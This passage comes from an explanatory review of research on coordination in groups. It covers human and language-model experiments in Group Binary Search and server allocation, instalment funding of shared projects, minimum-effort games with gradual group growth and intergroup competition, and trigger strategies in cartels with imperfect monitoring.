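People did react less after a reversal. When the message switched between "too high" and "too low", they cut the size of their changes by 1.55 points on average, compared with 0.11 when the message stayed the same. This is consistent with the derivation, since a reversal shows that the group has just overcorrected. To test how much reacting less helps, Roberts and Goldstone simulated groups of the same sizes playing with directional feedback. Simulated players who chose a random step in the right direction each round needed 13.6 rounds. Those who tended to shrink their steps as the game went on, whatever the feedback, still needed 12.0 rounds because they often slowed down while far from the target. Those who shrank their steps only after a reversal needed 10.3, close to the 10.5 that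 people took.

Large and small groups also organised themselves differently. In large groups, fewer members changed their number in any one round, and each member's reactions became more consistent as a game went on. Members tended to grow less alike over the ten games, with some reacting strongly and others hardly at all. The large groups whose members differed most solved the game fastest. In small groups, members grew more alike, and differences between them did not predict how quickly the group solved the game.

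Many members of large groups said afterwards that they had stopped reacting near the target because they assumed someone else would react and feared overshooting. This would be free riding in a public-goods game, but here it often helped the group, and Roberts and Goldstone point out that punishing inactive members could make the whole group do worse. They also note that a group could get stuck if too many people drop out. At least one person in every large group had moved in the opposite direction to the feedback to cancel out an expected overreaction, and the analysis indicates that groups would have finished sooner without this.

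Only four of the groups had ten or more members, so the evidence for roles in large groups is limited. It is also correlational, and groups that coordinated well for other reasons might have found it easier to settle into roles. Still, the derivation gives a reason to expect roles to help, because a large group in which everybody reacts is likely to have too high a total.

### Language models tend to overcorrect

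Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in response to a written prompt, so an experimenter can form a group of them by giving each its own prompt and its own record of the game. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, set up 18 groups with the same sizes and targets as the student groups. They tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, mostly in self-play, where every player is a copy of the same model. Each agent saw its own past numbers and the shared feedback from every game so far, but not the others' numbers. Some prompts asked the model to answer immediately, and others asked it to think step by step first.

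The table compares the average number of rounds per game, with a limit of 15. For the models, it gives the range across the combinations of model and prompt in self-play.

| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, numerical feedback | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| Models, numerical feedback | 5.0–11.3 | 8.1–15.0 | 11.6–15.0 |
| People, directional feedback | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
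| Models, directional feedback | 6.7–9.0 | 7.6–12.5 | 12.4–14.6 |

People did better than most of the models with numerical feedback. With directional feedback, the comparison is harder to judge, because Maini and colleagues give higher averages for people than Roberts and Goldstone published for the same experiment. In small groups, for example, people averaged 9.3 rounds according to the newer paper and 6.8 according to the older one. All seven combinations of model and prompt beat the newer figure, but only two beat the older one, both narrowly. The models' weakness is clearest with numerical feedback, which often made them slower than directional feedback did. When it answered straight away, Llama 3.3 used all 15 rounds in every numerical game with four or more players.

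Maini and colleagues also measured how strongly groups reacted, by fitting a line to the change in a group's sum against its previous error. The slope of this line is −g in the derivation, and a slope of −1 means the group corrected the whole error on average. The slope averaged −0.767 for people and −1.386 for models, and the model's slope was steeper than the human one in 19 of 21 comparisons. People therefore tended to leave about 23% of the error uncorrected, while models tended to overshoot by about 39% of it.

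Overshooting by 39% is not enough to explain the models' failures, since a total of 1.386 is well inside the range in which groups converge. An error of 20 would shrink to about 8, then 3, then 1. Stronger overshooting does explain some cases. In groups of four to seven, Llama 3.3 had a slope of −1.883 when it answered straight away. At that rate, a group that starts 20 off is still about 6 off after ten corrections. But in the largest groups, the same model had a slope of −1.562, which should have brought it to the target in time, and it still used every round. When DeepSeek-V3 answered straight away in the largest groups, it reacted less strongly than people did, with a slope of −0.517, but still needed 14.7 rounds.

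A likely reason is that the fitted line mostly reflects large errors, while the games stall on small ones. If the sum is 3 too low and 17 agents each raise their number by one, the sum rises by 17, nearly six times the error. To hit the target, most agents have to keep their numbers, and the models hardly ever did this. Their games often began with nearly every agent changing its number each round, and the rate stayed high to the end, whereas people in medium and large groups mostly stopped changing theirs as they neared the target. No language-model agent ever kept the same number for an entire game, while 4% of people in small groups, 12% in medium groups and 19% in large groups did so with numerical feedback.

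People also improved with practice. On average they needed 0.57 fewer rounds with each new numerical game and 0.91 fewer with each new directional one. The models showed no clear improvement under either kind of feedback, although they had access to the full record. Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse with numerical feedback when it reasoned step by step. These results concern learning within one session, not training agents on a shared reward over many episodes.

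Three attempted remedies did little. Changing how random the models' answers were made almost no difference. Mixing different models in one group made their behaviour more varied but not more successful: small mixed groups needed 13.8 rounds with numerical feedback, more than any model needed in self-play. In further tests with small groups, Maini and colleagues told agents to develop a distinct role and to react less if the others seemed to be reacting too much, and also showed them the group's total. The derivation supports this advice, but results were worse in five of the six comparisons. The models' written reasoning often discussed what the other players might be doing, so they could evidently describe such a strategy more easily than they could carry it out.

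### Prompting agents to differ

If copies of a model react too much alike, giving each copy a different prompt might help. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a directional version of the game. The agents saw their own past guesses and whether the sum had been too high or too low, but did not know how many others were playing.

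Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents to see what made the game hard. Each added member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, if groups of 3 succeeded 80% of the time, groups of 15 would succeed about 60% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. Randomness probably helps because it makes copies of the same model behave differently.

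The main experiment used 600 groups of ten, 200 for each of three prompts. The plain prompt only explained how to play the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The third prompt added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

All three prompts also told the agents to start with binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible. This is efficient for one player but works poorly for ten. If the target is 75 and ten agents all use binary search, their guesses add up to 70 when each guesses 7 and to 80 when each guesses 8. An agent that treats the feedback as information about its own number will conclude that 7 is too low and 8 is too high, which leaves no whole number to guess. The group can succeed if five agents guess 7 and five guess 8, but the strategy gives them no way to determine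 who should guess which. Riedl simulated identical players who followed the strategy strictly and found that they succeeded only when the target was divisible by the size of the group. A group of ten could therefore reach only five of the targets from 51 to 100. The prompts pushed the agents towards a shared strategy that fails for most targets unless some of them depart from it.

Groups' success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts, but the agents' behavior did. Riedl tested whether members of a group consistently guessed higher or lower than each other, or changed their guesses at different rates over time. Such differences were more common with personas, and more common still when agents also had to think about the others.

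Riedl also measured synergy, which here means information that several sources give together but none gives alone. For example, when a staircase light has a switch at each end, you need to know the positions of both to tell whether the light is on. In the game, Riedl tested whether two agents' current guesses together predicted their next guesses in a way that neither guess did alone, and compared the result with the same calculation on shuffled data. By this measure, 37% of groups with the plain prompt showed significant synergy, compared with 44% of those with personas and 18% of those told to think about the others.

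Riedl also tested whether three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The evidence for this was clear only in groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents. Riedl takes this to mean that the instruction turned a loose collection of agents into a more stable group with a common aim.

The synergy results have several weaknesses. A group that swings back and forth without ever solving the game can score highly, because synergy measures only how guesses depend on each other. The game also yields little data, since it is short and the main analysis sorted guesses into two categories. With three categories, which prompts passed the test depended on how the analysis allowed for trends over time. Riedl also tested whether the group's present error predicted its next error better than the members' guesses did separately. Only 3.5% of groups gave a significant result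 on their own, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the claim depends on the pooled result for all groups, which was highly significant.

The link to success is also weak. Riedl looked for it in the first ten rounds because unsuccessful groups played longer and would otherwise have counted for more. Neither synergy nor its opposite, redundancy (information that each source gives on its own), predicted success by itself. Groups with more of both succeeded more often, which Riedl interprets as a benefit from combining different contributions with a shared aim.

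The derivation suggests one reason why roles might appear without helping much. An agent that always guesses five points higher than the others has a distinct role, but if it also changes its guess as much as they do, g stays the same. The people in large groups who kept the same guess reacted less strongly than the others, which does change g. Riedl's test counts both kinds of difference.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups of ten for each prompt. The table shows the percentage of groups that succeeded and, in brackets, the percentage whose members differed measurably.

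| Model | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and thinking about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 (86) | 14 (92) | 5.5 (80) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 (68) | 59 (77) | 61 (86) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 (64) | 75 (77) | 71 (86) |
| Qwen3 | 51 (89) | 71 (94) | 58 (97) |

Personas raised success by 15 percentage points for Gemini and 20 for Qwen3, more than chance would usually produce with 100 groups per prompt. So prompts may help some models, even though they made no clear difference to GPT-4.1. Adding an instruction to think about the other agents did not increase the gain from personas in either Gemini or Qwen3. Agents using Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, differed from each other in most groups but rarely reached the target, so differences between members are not enough for success.

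Many Qwen3 agents also got stuck deliberating endlessly about what the others were doing, though the agents noticed that the feedback was inconsistent and often that the group was oscillating. Riedl made them more reliable by adding an instruction to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

### Newer models

All of these models were old by late 2026, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. A later test of the game also used an older and much smaller model, so it does not settle how current models would perform. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, gave groups of ten Qwen2.5-7B agents targets between 0 and 500 and directional feedback. Their scores imply an average miss of about 67 per round, weighted toward early rounds. When every agent could also see the past guesses of all nine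 others, the average miss fell to about 44. Seeing the others' guesses evidently helped, but these agents were no longer adjusting to the result alone.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested much newer models on a related task. In one experiment, 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had a job to send to one of two servers. One server could take six jobs per round and the other two. Every agent saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All 16 first chose the larger server, which rejected ten of the jobs. Those ten agents all switched to the smaller server, which rejected eight, and those eight all switched back. This happened in all 12 groups. When the agents could not see the request counts, most of those with rejected jobs tried the larger server again,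 and the group finished sooner.

This is the same kind of overcorrection as in Group Binary Search, where each agent responds sensibly to shared feedback but their combined response is far too large. It differs from Group Binary Search because each agent's only goal was its own job and Luna was running with little or no extended reasoning. Copies of one model often make the same choice when they see the same information, which *Theory of Scene* (2026) also found in other tasks.

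Even a very small difference between agents can help them divide work. In another experiment, Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol and of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread their requests more evenly across the servers and completed more jobs when their members had different numbers than when they all had the same one. The different numbers barely changed how often agents chose each server overall. They affected only which agents chose which server at the same time, which let the agents divide the work without exchanging messages.

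## Raising effort and group size step by step

In Group Binary Search, a wrong guess wasted only time. In many other groups, members lose what they put in if the others fail to match it, so they have reason to hold back even when everyone wants the group to succeed. A group can limit this risk by starting small, either by raising each member's effort in steps or by beginning with a few members and adding others once those few have succeeded.

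### Paying in instalments

*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns paying towards a project. Neither can recover a payment, and the project is worth nothing until they finish it. Doubling a payment more than doubles the burden on the partner who makes it, so both have a reason to spread their payments out. The partner whose turn it is pays just enough to make it worthwhile for the other to continue. Some projects that would benefit both partners still never get finished, because one partner's past payments do not oblige the other to pay.

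In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, Marx and Matthews (2000) model a project to which any number of people can give any amount in any period. The project yields some benefit as it grows, and contributors see only the total given each period.

Suppose two neighbours want to cover a shared lane with \$90 of gravel. Each dollar spent is worth 60 cents to each of them, and finishing the lane is worth an extra \$5 to each. A dollar therefore costs the neighbour who gives it a net 40 cents. If both pay \$45, each ends up \$14 better off. But if they have only one chance to pay, a neighbour who expects the other to give \$45 can save a net \$18 by giving nothing, and loses only the \$5 for finishing.

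Suppose instead that they can pay on three dates and see the running total after each. They plan to pay \$20 each on the first date, \$15 on the second and \$10 on the third, and each will stop if the other withholds a payment.

| Date | Each pays | Net saving from paying nothing | Loss if the other then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | \$20 | \$8 | \$10 |
| Second | \$15 | \$6 | \$7 |
| Third | \$10 | \$4 | \$5 |

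A neighbour who withholds a payment now loses more than she saves, whichever date she picks. She saves only one instalment before the other reacts, but risks everything she would have gained from the rest of the plan. On the last date she has no later payments to lose, so her only reason to pay is the \$5 for finishing. Without it, neither would pay on the third date, so neither would have a reason to pay on the second or, in turn, the first.

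The threat to stop is credible because stopping is the other neighbour's best reply to withholding. On the last date, neither will pay more than \$12.50, since a larger payment would cost more than finishing is worth, so together they can raise at most \$25. If one of them withheld \$15 on the second date, they would still need \$35 and could not finish. Each further dollar the other neighbour paid would then lose her 40 cents.

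The plan can survive a small mistake. If one neighbour pays \$12 instead of \$15 on the second date, the two need \$23 on the last date and can still finish by paying \$11.50 each. But if they always respond this way, either neighbour can hold back \$3 on purpose and make the other cover half of it. A group that refuses to cover any shortfall avoids this problem, but it can lose the whole project over one mistake.

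Marx and Matthews found that contributors can essentially complete a project in this way if they have many periods in which to give, similar preferences, and either patience or short gaps between periods. The result covers equilibria in which contributors would carry out their threats. In some of these equilibria, the time to completion shrinks towards zero as the periods get shorter, so a project funded in small instalments need not be slow. Contributors need to see only the running total, because they can stop giving without knowing who held back.

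People do give more in instalments, but perhaps not because they can threaten to stop. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) compared groups that could give over several rounds with groups that had to give all at once. Contributions were higher over several rounds, but the increase did not appear to depend on whether finishing brought an extra payoff or on whether players could react to what others had given. Players who cannot react cannot threaten to stop, so something else must have raised contributions in those groups.

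### Working harder near the end

In the lane example, the instalments shrink over time because the threat to stop weakens as there is less left to lose. Georgiadis and Powell (2019) describe projects, such as open-source software and fundraising campaigns, in which progress is gradual and the payoff comes only when total contributions reach a threshold. In a model of such projects, *Projects and Team Dynamics* (Georgiadis, 2015) showed the opposite pattern, with team members working harder as the project nears completion.

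A simplified version without luck can be solved by hand. Suppose $n$ identical agents each receive $V$ when they finish, and each chooses its effort $a$ according to how much work remains. In each period, effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$ and produces $a$ units of progress. The marginal cost of effort is again $a$, so each agent raises its effort until $a$ equals the value to it of one more unit of progress.

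Let $J$ be what an agent expects from the rest of the project, after subtracting its future effort. The n agents together make $na$ units of progress per period, which raises $J$ by $na^2$. After subtracting the agent's own effort cost, this gain must make up for the period of waiting. If the discount rate is $r$, then

$$rJ = na^2-\frac{a^2}{2}$$

When no work remains, $J$ equals $V$. Solving backwards from there gives each agent's effort when $R$ units of work remain:

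$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2rV}{2n-1}}-\frac{r}{2n-1}\,R$$

Effort rises steadily as $R$ falls. The table gives each agent's effort when finishing is worth 100 to each of them and the discount rate is 6% per period.

| Work remaining | Two agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| Almost none | 2.00 | 1.15 |

Agents work harder as they near completion because each unit of progress becomes worth much more to them. When completion is far off, they discount the payoff from finishing heavily and still have a lot of work to do before they get it. Unlike agents who add up their efforts only once, these agents also encourage each other to work harder, because one agent's progress brings the others closer to the payoff.

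Close to the end, each member of the pair works harder than each member of the group of five, but further away each member of the pair works less. Georgiadis found the same reversal in his model. A pair would not start a project that needed 120 units of work, because its effort reaches zero at 100. Five agents would start it, since each can count on four others to bring the payoff forward. Extra members can therefore get a long project started when contributions add up, but when the lowest contribution sets the result, each extra member is another person who might hold the group back.

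### Large groups from a standing start

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had seven groups of 14 to 16 people play ten rounds of their minimum-effort game, with efforts from 1 to 7. Players learned only the group's minimum after each round. According to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, no group's minimum exceeded 4, and in two groups it was 1 in every round. After the third round it was 1 in all seven groups. But when the experimenters put people in fixed pairs, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7.

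In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) collected the fifth-round minimums from these and other experiments with similar games.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Most players start with a high or middling choice. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, used the original game with groups of seven and published every choice. About half the players chose 7 in the first round, and most of the others chose middle numbers. One group opened with three 7s, three 4s and a 3. The players who chose 7 earned 50 points each, while the one who chose 3 earned 90. In the second round only one player still chose 7, and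 another dropped to 2. By the third round the minimum was 1, and the game ended with all seven players choosing 1.

A pair can recover from a poor first round more easily than a large group. If two players choose different efforts, the lower one can raise the result alone. In a large group, if two players tie for the lowest effort, neither can raise the result alone, and one who tries pays for the extra effort and gains nothing. But a pair also needs to stay together over multiple rounds. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that people in the original experiments did not reach the best outcome when the experimenters randomly assigned them a new partner each round.

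The original experiments also tested whether a large group could learn to succeed under easier conditions. In six sessions, the experimenters temporarily removed the penalty for choosing more than the minimum, so high effort carried no risk. Effort quickly rose, and four of the groups had played efficient rounds by the time the penalty returned, but their effort still collapsed. Success in the easy game evidently did not convince players that the others would keep choosing 7 once it was risky.

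### Adding members slowly

Weber tried to grow a large group from a small one that was already succeeding. He gathered twelve students for each session and gave them all a schedule showing who would join when. The first two students played alone for five or six rounds. A third then joined, and after two to four more rounds the group grew by about one member per round until all twelve were playing. Each session lasted 22 rounds.

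In nine sessions, the students waiting to join sat in the room and saw the minimum after every round, and everyone knew they had seen it. In three others, they waited in another room and joined without knowing any earlier result. Weber also ran five control sessions, in which twelve students played together from the start for twelve rounds. The table gives each group's minimum in its fourth round with twelve members.

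| Type of group | Minimum in each session |
|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grown, newcomers saw earlier results | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grown, newcomers saw nothing | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups whose newcomers had seen the results kept a minimum of 7 as they grew from two members to twelve. No control group reached a minimum of 7 in any round. A fourth group stayed at 5 until the last round, and a fifth did not fall below 3 while it was growing. But three others were already at 1 when the twelfth member joined, and only one group was still at 7 in the final round. When Weber counted each session as a single observation, the difference between these groups and the controls was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The experiment shows that large groups can sustain high effort when they grow this way, but it gives only a rough idea of how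 often they do.

The groups whose newcomers had seen nothing began equally well but failed quickly. Their minimum was below 7 by the time they had four members and 1 by the time they had eight. At least six of the ten newcomers in each session chose less than 7 when they first played, so the failure was not due to one unusually cautious person.

Both results fit the earlier calculation, in which a player choosing between 7 and 1 needs to be more than 50% sure that all the others will choose 7. Suppose players think a stranger will choose 7 with probability 0.9. In a group of twelve strangers, each player sees only a 31% chance that the other eleven will all choose 7. Now suppose eleven members have played 7 together often enough to put that probability at 0.995 for each other, and one newcomer arrives. Each of the eleven sees an 86% chance that everyone else will choose 7. A newcomer who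 has watched them succeed, and is as confident in each of them as they are in each other, sees a 95% chance.

A newcomer who has seen nothing is still facing eleven strangers and should choose 1. If the existing members know this, they should also choose 1. This is why it matters that everyone knew what the newcomers had seen.

The size of each step also matters. If a group of five takes on seven newcomers at once, each of the five sees only a 47% chance that everyone else will choose 7, even if the newcomers know the group's history. The same seven people could join one at a time without the chance ever falling below 85%.

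Small steps still leave many chances for coordination to fail. If each of ten newcomers chooses 7 on arrival with probability 0.9, all ten do so only about 35% of the time. In Weber's growth sessions, 24 of the 34 falls in the minimum came in a round when the group grew. A growing group therefore also needs to recover from a newcomer's low choice before the next newcomer arrives.

Weber's schedules did not allow for this, because they added members whether or not the group was doing well. In a separate experiment, he let a participant acting as manager decide when to add people. All four managers first grew their groups too quickly, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again with small groups, grew them more slowly, and ended with twelve members each and minimums of 6 and 7.

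Groups can also learn to expect the minimum to fall when they grow. In one of Weber's original sessions, the minimum fell by one as the group grew, and several members began to lower their choices in advance. In one session with a manager, the minimum fell every time the group grew but rose by exactly one in each round without a newcomer. By the later rounds, all twelve members were following this pattern without having discussed it.

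### Raising the stakes slowly

A group with fixed membership can gradually raise the amount each member risks. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a game where each player either contributed a set amount or gave nothing, and the group succeeded only if everyone contributed. Some groups faced high stakes from the start, some began with low stakes and then jumped to high ones, and some moved up gradually. Once the stakes were high, the groups that had moved up gradually were the most successful. The groups that jumped had also started with low stakes, so a low starting point was not enough by itself.

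This fits what happened when van Huyck and colleagues brought back the penalty for aiming too high. Their groups had succeeded, but then went from no risk to full risk in a single large step. A record of success seems to persuade people mainly when the next task looks much like the last one, as when a group grows from eleven members to twelve or a stake rises from \$5 to \$6.

Devetag and Ortmann's survey describes two other experiments in which cheaper exploration helped. Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) had people play more rounds for less money per round, so testing a higher effort in any one round cost less. More groups improved, though not all reached the best outcome. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2001) let groups of five or seven choose among 101 effort levels over about twice the usual number of rounds, and effort tended to creep upwards. But the group's result depended on the second-lowest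 or fourth-lowest choice instead of the minimum, so one cautious player could not hold the group down. The experiment also changed both the number of rounds and the size of the steps, which makes it hard to tell which helped.

### Competition between groups

Weber acknowledged that growing a group slowly does not help a group that is already large and stuck at low effort. Its members need some reason to raise their effort together. Bornstein and colleagues tested whether a rival group could provide that reason. They paired groups of seven for ten rounds and showed everyone both groups' minimum efforts after each round. Members of the group with the higher minimum received the usual payoffs, and members of the other group received nothing. If the groups tied, everyone received half the usual payoffs.

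First-round choices were about the same with and without competition. By the last round, the average minimum was 4.1 in the competing groups, compared with 2.2 in groups that saw only their own result and 2.25 in groups that also saw another group's result but did not compete with it. The individual choices in the paper's appendix give slightly lower averages for the first two conditions, 3.8 and 1.7, but the gap is about the same. Seeing that another group was doing better made little difference unless it affected what people earned.

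One competing group fell to a minimum of 1 in the third round and then climbed to 7 by the eighth. Ordinary groups of this size rarely recover like this. Competing groups can because members of a losing group earn nothing whatever effort they choose, and so lose nothing by trying a higher one. The minimum rose after 51% of losses, compared with 23% of wins.

Competition of this kind raised effort, but it can leave players worse off than the coordination failure it was meant to fix. If both groups reach 7 and tie, each player earns 65 points. In the ordinary game, each player earns 70 points when everyone in the group chooses 1.

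In a milder version that avoided this problem, everyone received the usual payoffs and each member of the winning group got a bonus of 100 points. The average minimum in the last round was 3.5, not significantly higher than without competition, though average effort rose somewhat. The evidence for the milder version is therefore weaker, and it comes from only ten groups.

Paying a struggling group a bonus for its own success can also help it recover. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment by Brandts and Cooper (2006) in which firms of one manager and four workers first had trouble coordinating and then received a bonus for doing so. The bonus helped, but a larger one worked no better than a smaller one. This suggests that it worked partly as a focal point, a visible change that all the workers could take as a signal to try again.

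### How normal failure is

After the early experiments, the economist Colin Camerer wrote in a 2003 textbook that coordination failure is common. Devetag and Ortmann concluded nearly the opposite, that it is probably "the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it. They found that people coordinate better when groups are smaller, effort costs less, the best outcome pays more, the same people keep meeting, and they can talk.

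Both conclusions can be right because they concern different conditions. Devetag and Ortmann do not dispute the original result, and list several later experiments that reproduced it with groups of 6 to 14. Coordination normally fails in a large group that starts at full size, sees only the lowest effort any member chose, and pays for wasted effort. They argue that experimenters can prevent this failure by changing almost any of these conditions, and that most real groups already differ from the laboratory groups in at least one of them.

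But groups that cannot communicate can use fewer of these remedies. Several of the most effective in the survey involve messages, and another shows players how everyone's choices were distributed, which is more than they would learn from the result alone. The remaining options are to reduce the loss from a failed attempt, raise the reward for success, keep the same members together, or start small and grow.

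Devetag and Ortmann also rely on the idea that laboratory remedies resemble ordinary life, and Weber starts from the observation that many large firms and communities coordinate well. But the groups we can observe are those that survived. A firm whose founders never learned to work together, or that hired too fast and fell apart, is much less likely to be around to count. Large successful groups therefore show that growth is possible, but not how many attempts failed.

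## Keeping contributors in line when only the result is seen

A group that has reached a high level of effort still has to maintain it. In the lane example, a neighbour who saw the total fall short knew that the other had held back, and could stop paying. But when luck also affects the result, a bad result does not prove that anybody shirked. Villagers who share a field and work less after every poor harvest will sometimes punish a group in which everyone worked, but if they never respond to poor harvests, nobody has a reason to work.

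### Stopping for a time, then resuming

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) provides the standard model of this problem. It describes a cartel, a group of firms that keep the price of their product high by each selling less than it would like. A firm's contribution is its restraint, and the shared result is the market price. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm sells too much, but also if customers want less.

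The firms follow what economists call a trigger strategy:

1. Each firm produces its small share for as long as the price stays above a fixed level, the trigger price.
2. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to the larger output it would choose if the game were played only once. This is a price war.
3. The war lasts for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
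4. All the firms then return to their small shares, and the rule starts again.

In normal times, a firm that sells a little extra earns more immediately but makes a price war slightly more likely. The strategy is an equilibrium if the expected loss from that risk balances the immediate gain. During a price war, no firm gains by cutting its output alone, because each firm's output is already its best response to the others.

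The firms must all see the same price to start and end their price wars together. In the model, they also cannot punish one firm separately. They all sell the same product in the same market, so even if they suspected one firm, they could not lower its profits without lowering their own.

In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. As Green and Porter point out, each firm can work out that the others have no reason to overproduce, so when the price drops, every firm knows that demand was weak. The firms fight a price war anyway, because if they overlooked low prices that were nobody's fault, a firm could sell extra without risking a war, and every firm would do so.

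Firms at the start of an undeserved price war would prefer to call it off. Holmstrom's pay scheme has a similar problem, because agents who miss a target would all rather cancel the agreement than forfeit their pay. The firms' inability to talk may help keep the price war going, because no firm can propose ending it, and a firm that restricts its output alone only loses money.

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model well. In their example, which uses numbers close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a normal week has a 2.5% chance of setting off a price war, and each war lasts ten weeks. Normal periods then last 40 weeks on average, and the firms spend about a fifth of their time at war. In the model, these price wars help keep the cartel together, although economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was breaking down. A market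 with regular price wars may therefore not be competitive.

The firms could avoid some of this waste by restricting output less. A cartel that chooses its trigger and the length of its price wars to maximize total profit will produce somewhat more in normal times than a monopolist would. This gives up some profit during those times, but it also reduces the temptation to cheat, so the cartel needs fewer or shorter price wars.

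### The price of punishing bad luck

A smaller example shows how much these punishments reduce payoffs. Two partners can each work or shirk. If both work, each expects a payoff of 2 per period, and a partner who shirks alone gains an extra 1. If both shirk, each gets nothing, and neither would gain by working alone. The result is bad in 10% of periods when both work and in 40% when one shirks.

Shirking raises the chance of a bad result by 30 percentage points. To cancel out the gain of 1 from shirking, a bad result must therefore reduce each partner's future payoffs by 1/0.3, or about 3.33. But even when both partners work, they get a bad result in one period out of ten, so the punishments lower each partner's average payoff by 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.33 per period, to 1.67.

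In general, let $v$ be the payoff when everyone works and $g$ the gain from shirking. Let $p$ be the chance of a bad result when everyone works, and $L$ the number of times likelier it becomes when one agent shirks. A bad result must cost each agent $g/(Lp-p)$, and it occurs with probability $p$ even if nobody shirks. Multiplying the two gives the average loss, and $p$ cancels out:

$$\text{best symmetric payoff} = v-\frac{g}{L-1}$$

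The economists Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce published this formula in 1991. In the example, $L$ is 4, so the loss is 1/3. If shirking raised the chance of a bad result only from 10% to 12%, $L$ would be 1.2 and the loss would be 5. That is more than the 2 that the partners earn by working, so cooperation would fail. With these payoffs, cooperation can work only if $L$ is above 1.5.

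If a bad result occurs in 1% of periods when both partners work and 4% when one shirks, the partners lose no more to punishment on average than if the rates were 10% and 40%, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. But each punishment must be ten times as large, because a shirker is a tenth as likely to suffer it.

The discount rate does not appear in the formula, and patience only determines whether a large enough punishment exists. If the arrangement is worth 1.67 per period and a payoff next period is worth two thirds of the same payoff now, a partner loses 3.33 when the arrangement stops for good. Less patient partners cannot cooperate at all, because even ending the partnership would be too small a punishment. More patient partners can use a shorter stop. If they value a payoff 10% less for each period they wait, a two-period stop after a bad result is slightly too short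 to deter shirking, but a three-period stop is enough. Because three periods is slightly longer than necessary, they get the equivalent of 1.61 per period instead of 1.67. Even more patient partners could not get more than 1.67.

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce also showed that partners may do better if they learn the results less often. Suppose the two partners hear about two periods at a time and stop only if both went badly. Two bad results occur 1% of the time if both partners always work and 4% of the time if one of them shirks once. Ignoring discounting, the punishment must be 1/0.03, or 33.3, but the partners suffer it only once in a hundred two-period reviews. The average loss falls from 0.33 to 0.17 per period. Partners who see every result immediately cannot get this benefit, because if the first period goes well, they know that no punishment can follow, and both will shirk in the second.

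*Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships* (Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi, 2008) extended the formula to unequal partners who first agree how to divide the income from a good result. Each partner's loss depends on that partner's temptation to shirk and effect on the chance of failure, and the pair's total loss is the sum of the two partners' losses. When the partners are impatient or not very productive, repetition does not help them, and they do best to give all the income to the more productive partner, who then works alone.

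When two partners are patient and productive enough, a more even division gets both to work. The partner whose effort costs less and raises the chance of success more should then receive the smaller share. That partner gains less from shirking, so the pair can give more of the income to the one who is harder to motivate. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that partners with equal effort costs earn more together when their efforts are more equally effective.

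### When patience does not help

In the partnership with $q$ = 2.5 from the start of the report, the two members can put in any amount of effort. Each gets 0.3 per period in the one-shot equilibrium, where both put in 0.2, and would get 0.4 if both put in 0.4. Could they sustain the higher effort by punishing failures if they see only successes and failures?

A small increase in effort raises the chance of success by the same amount. If a failure also reduces each partner's future payoffs by $D$, a unit of effort is worth $1 + D$ to the partner who supplies it. The marginal burden of effort $a$ is $2qa = 5a$, so a partner will choose $a$ only if $D = 5a - 1$. The table shows what each partner is left with at different levels of effort.

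| Effort by each | Chance of failure | Payoff before punishments | Average cost of punishments | Payoff left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.375 | 0.200 | 0.175 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

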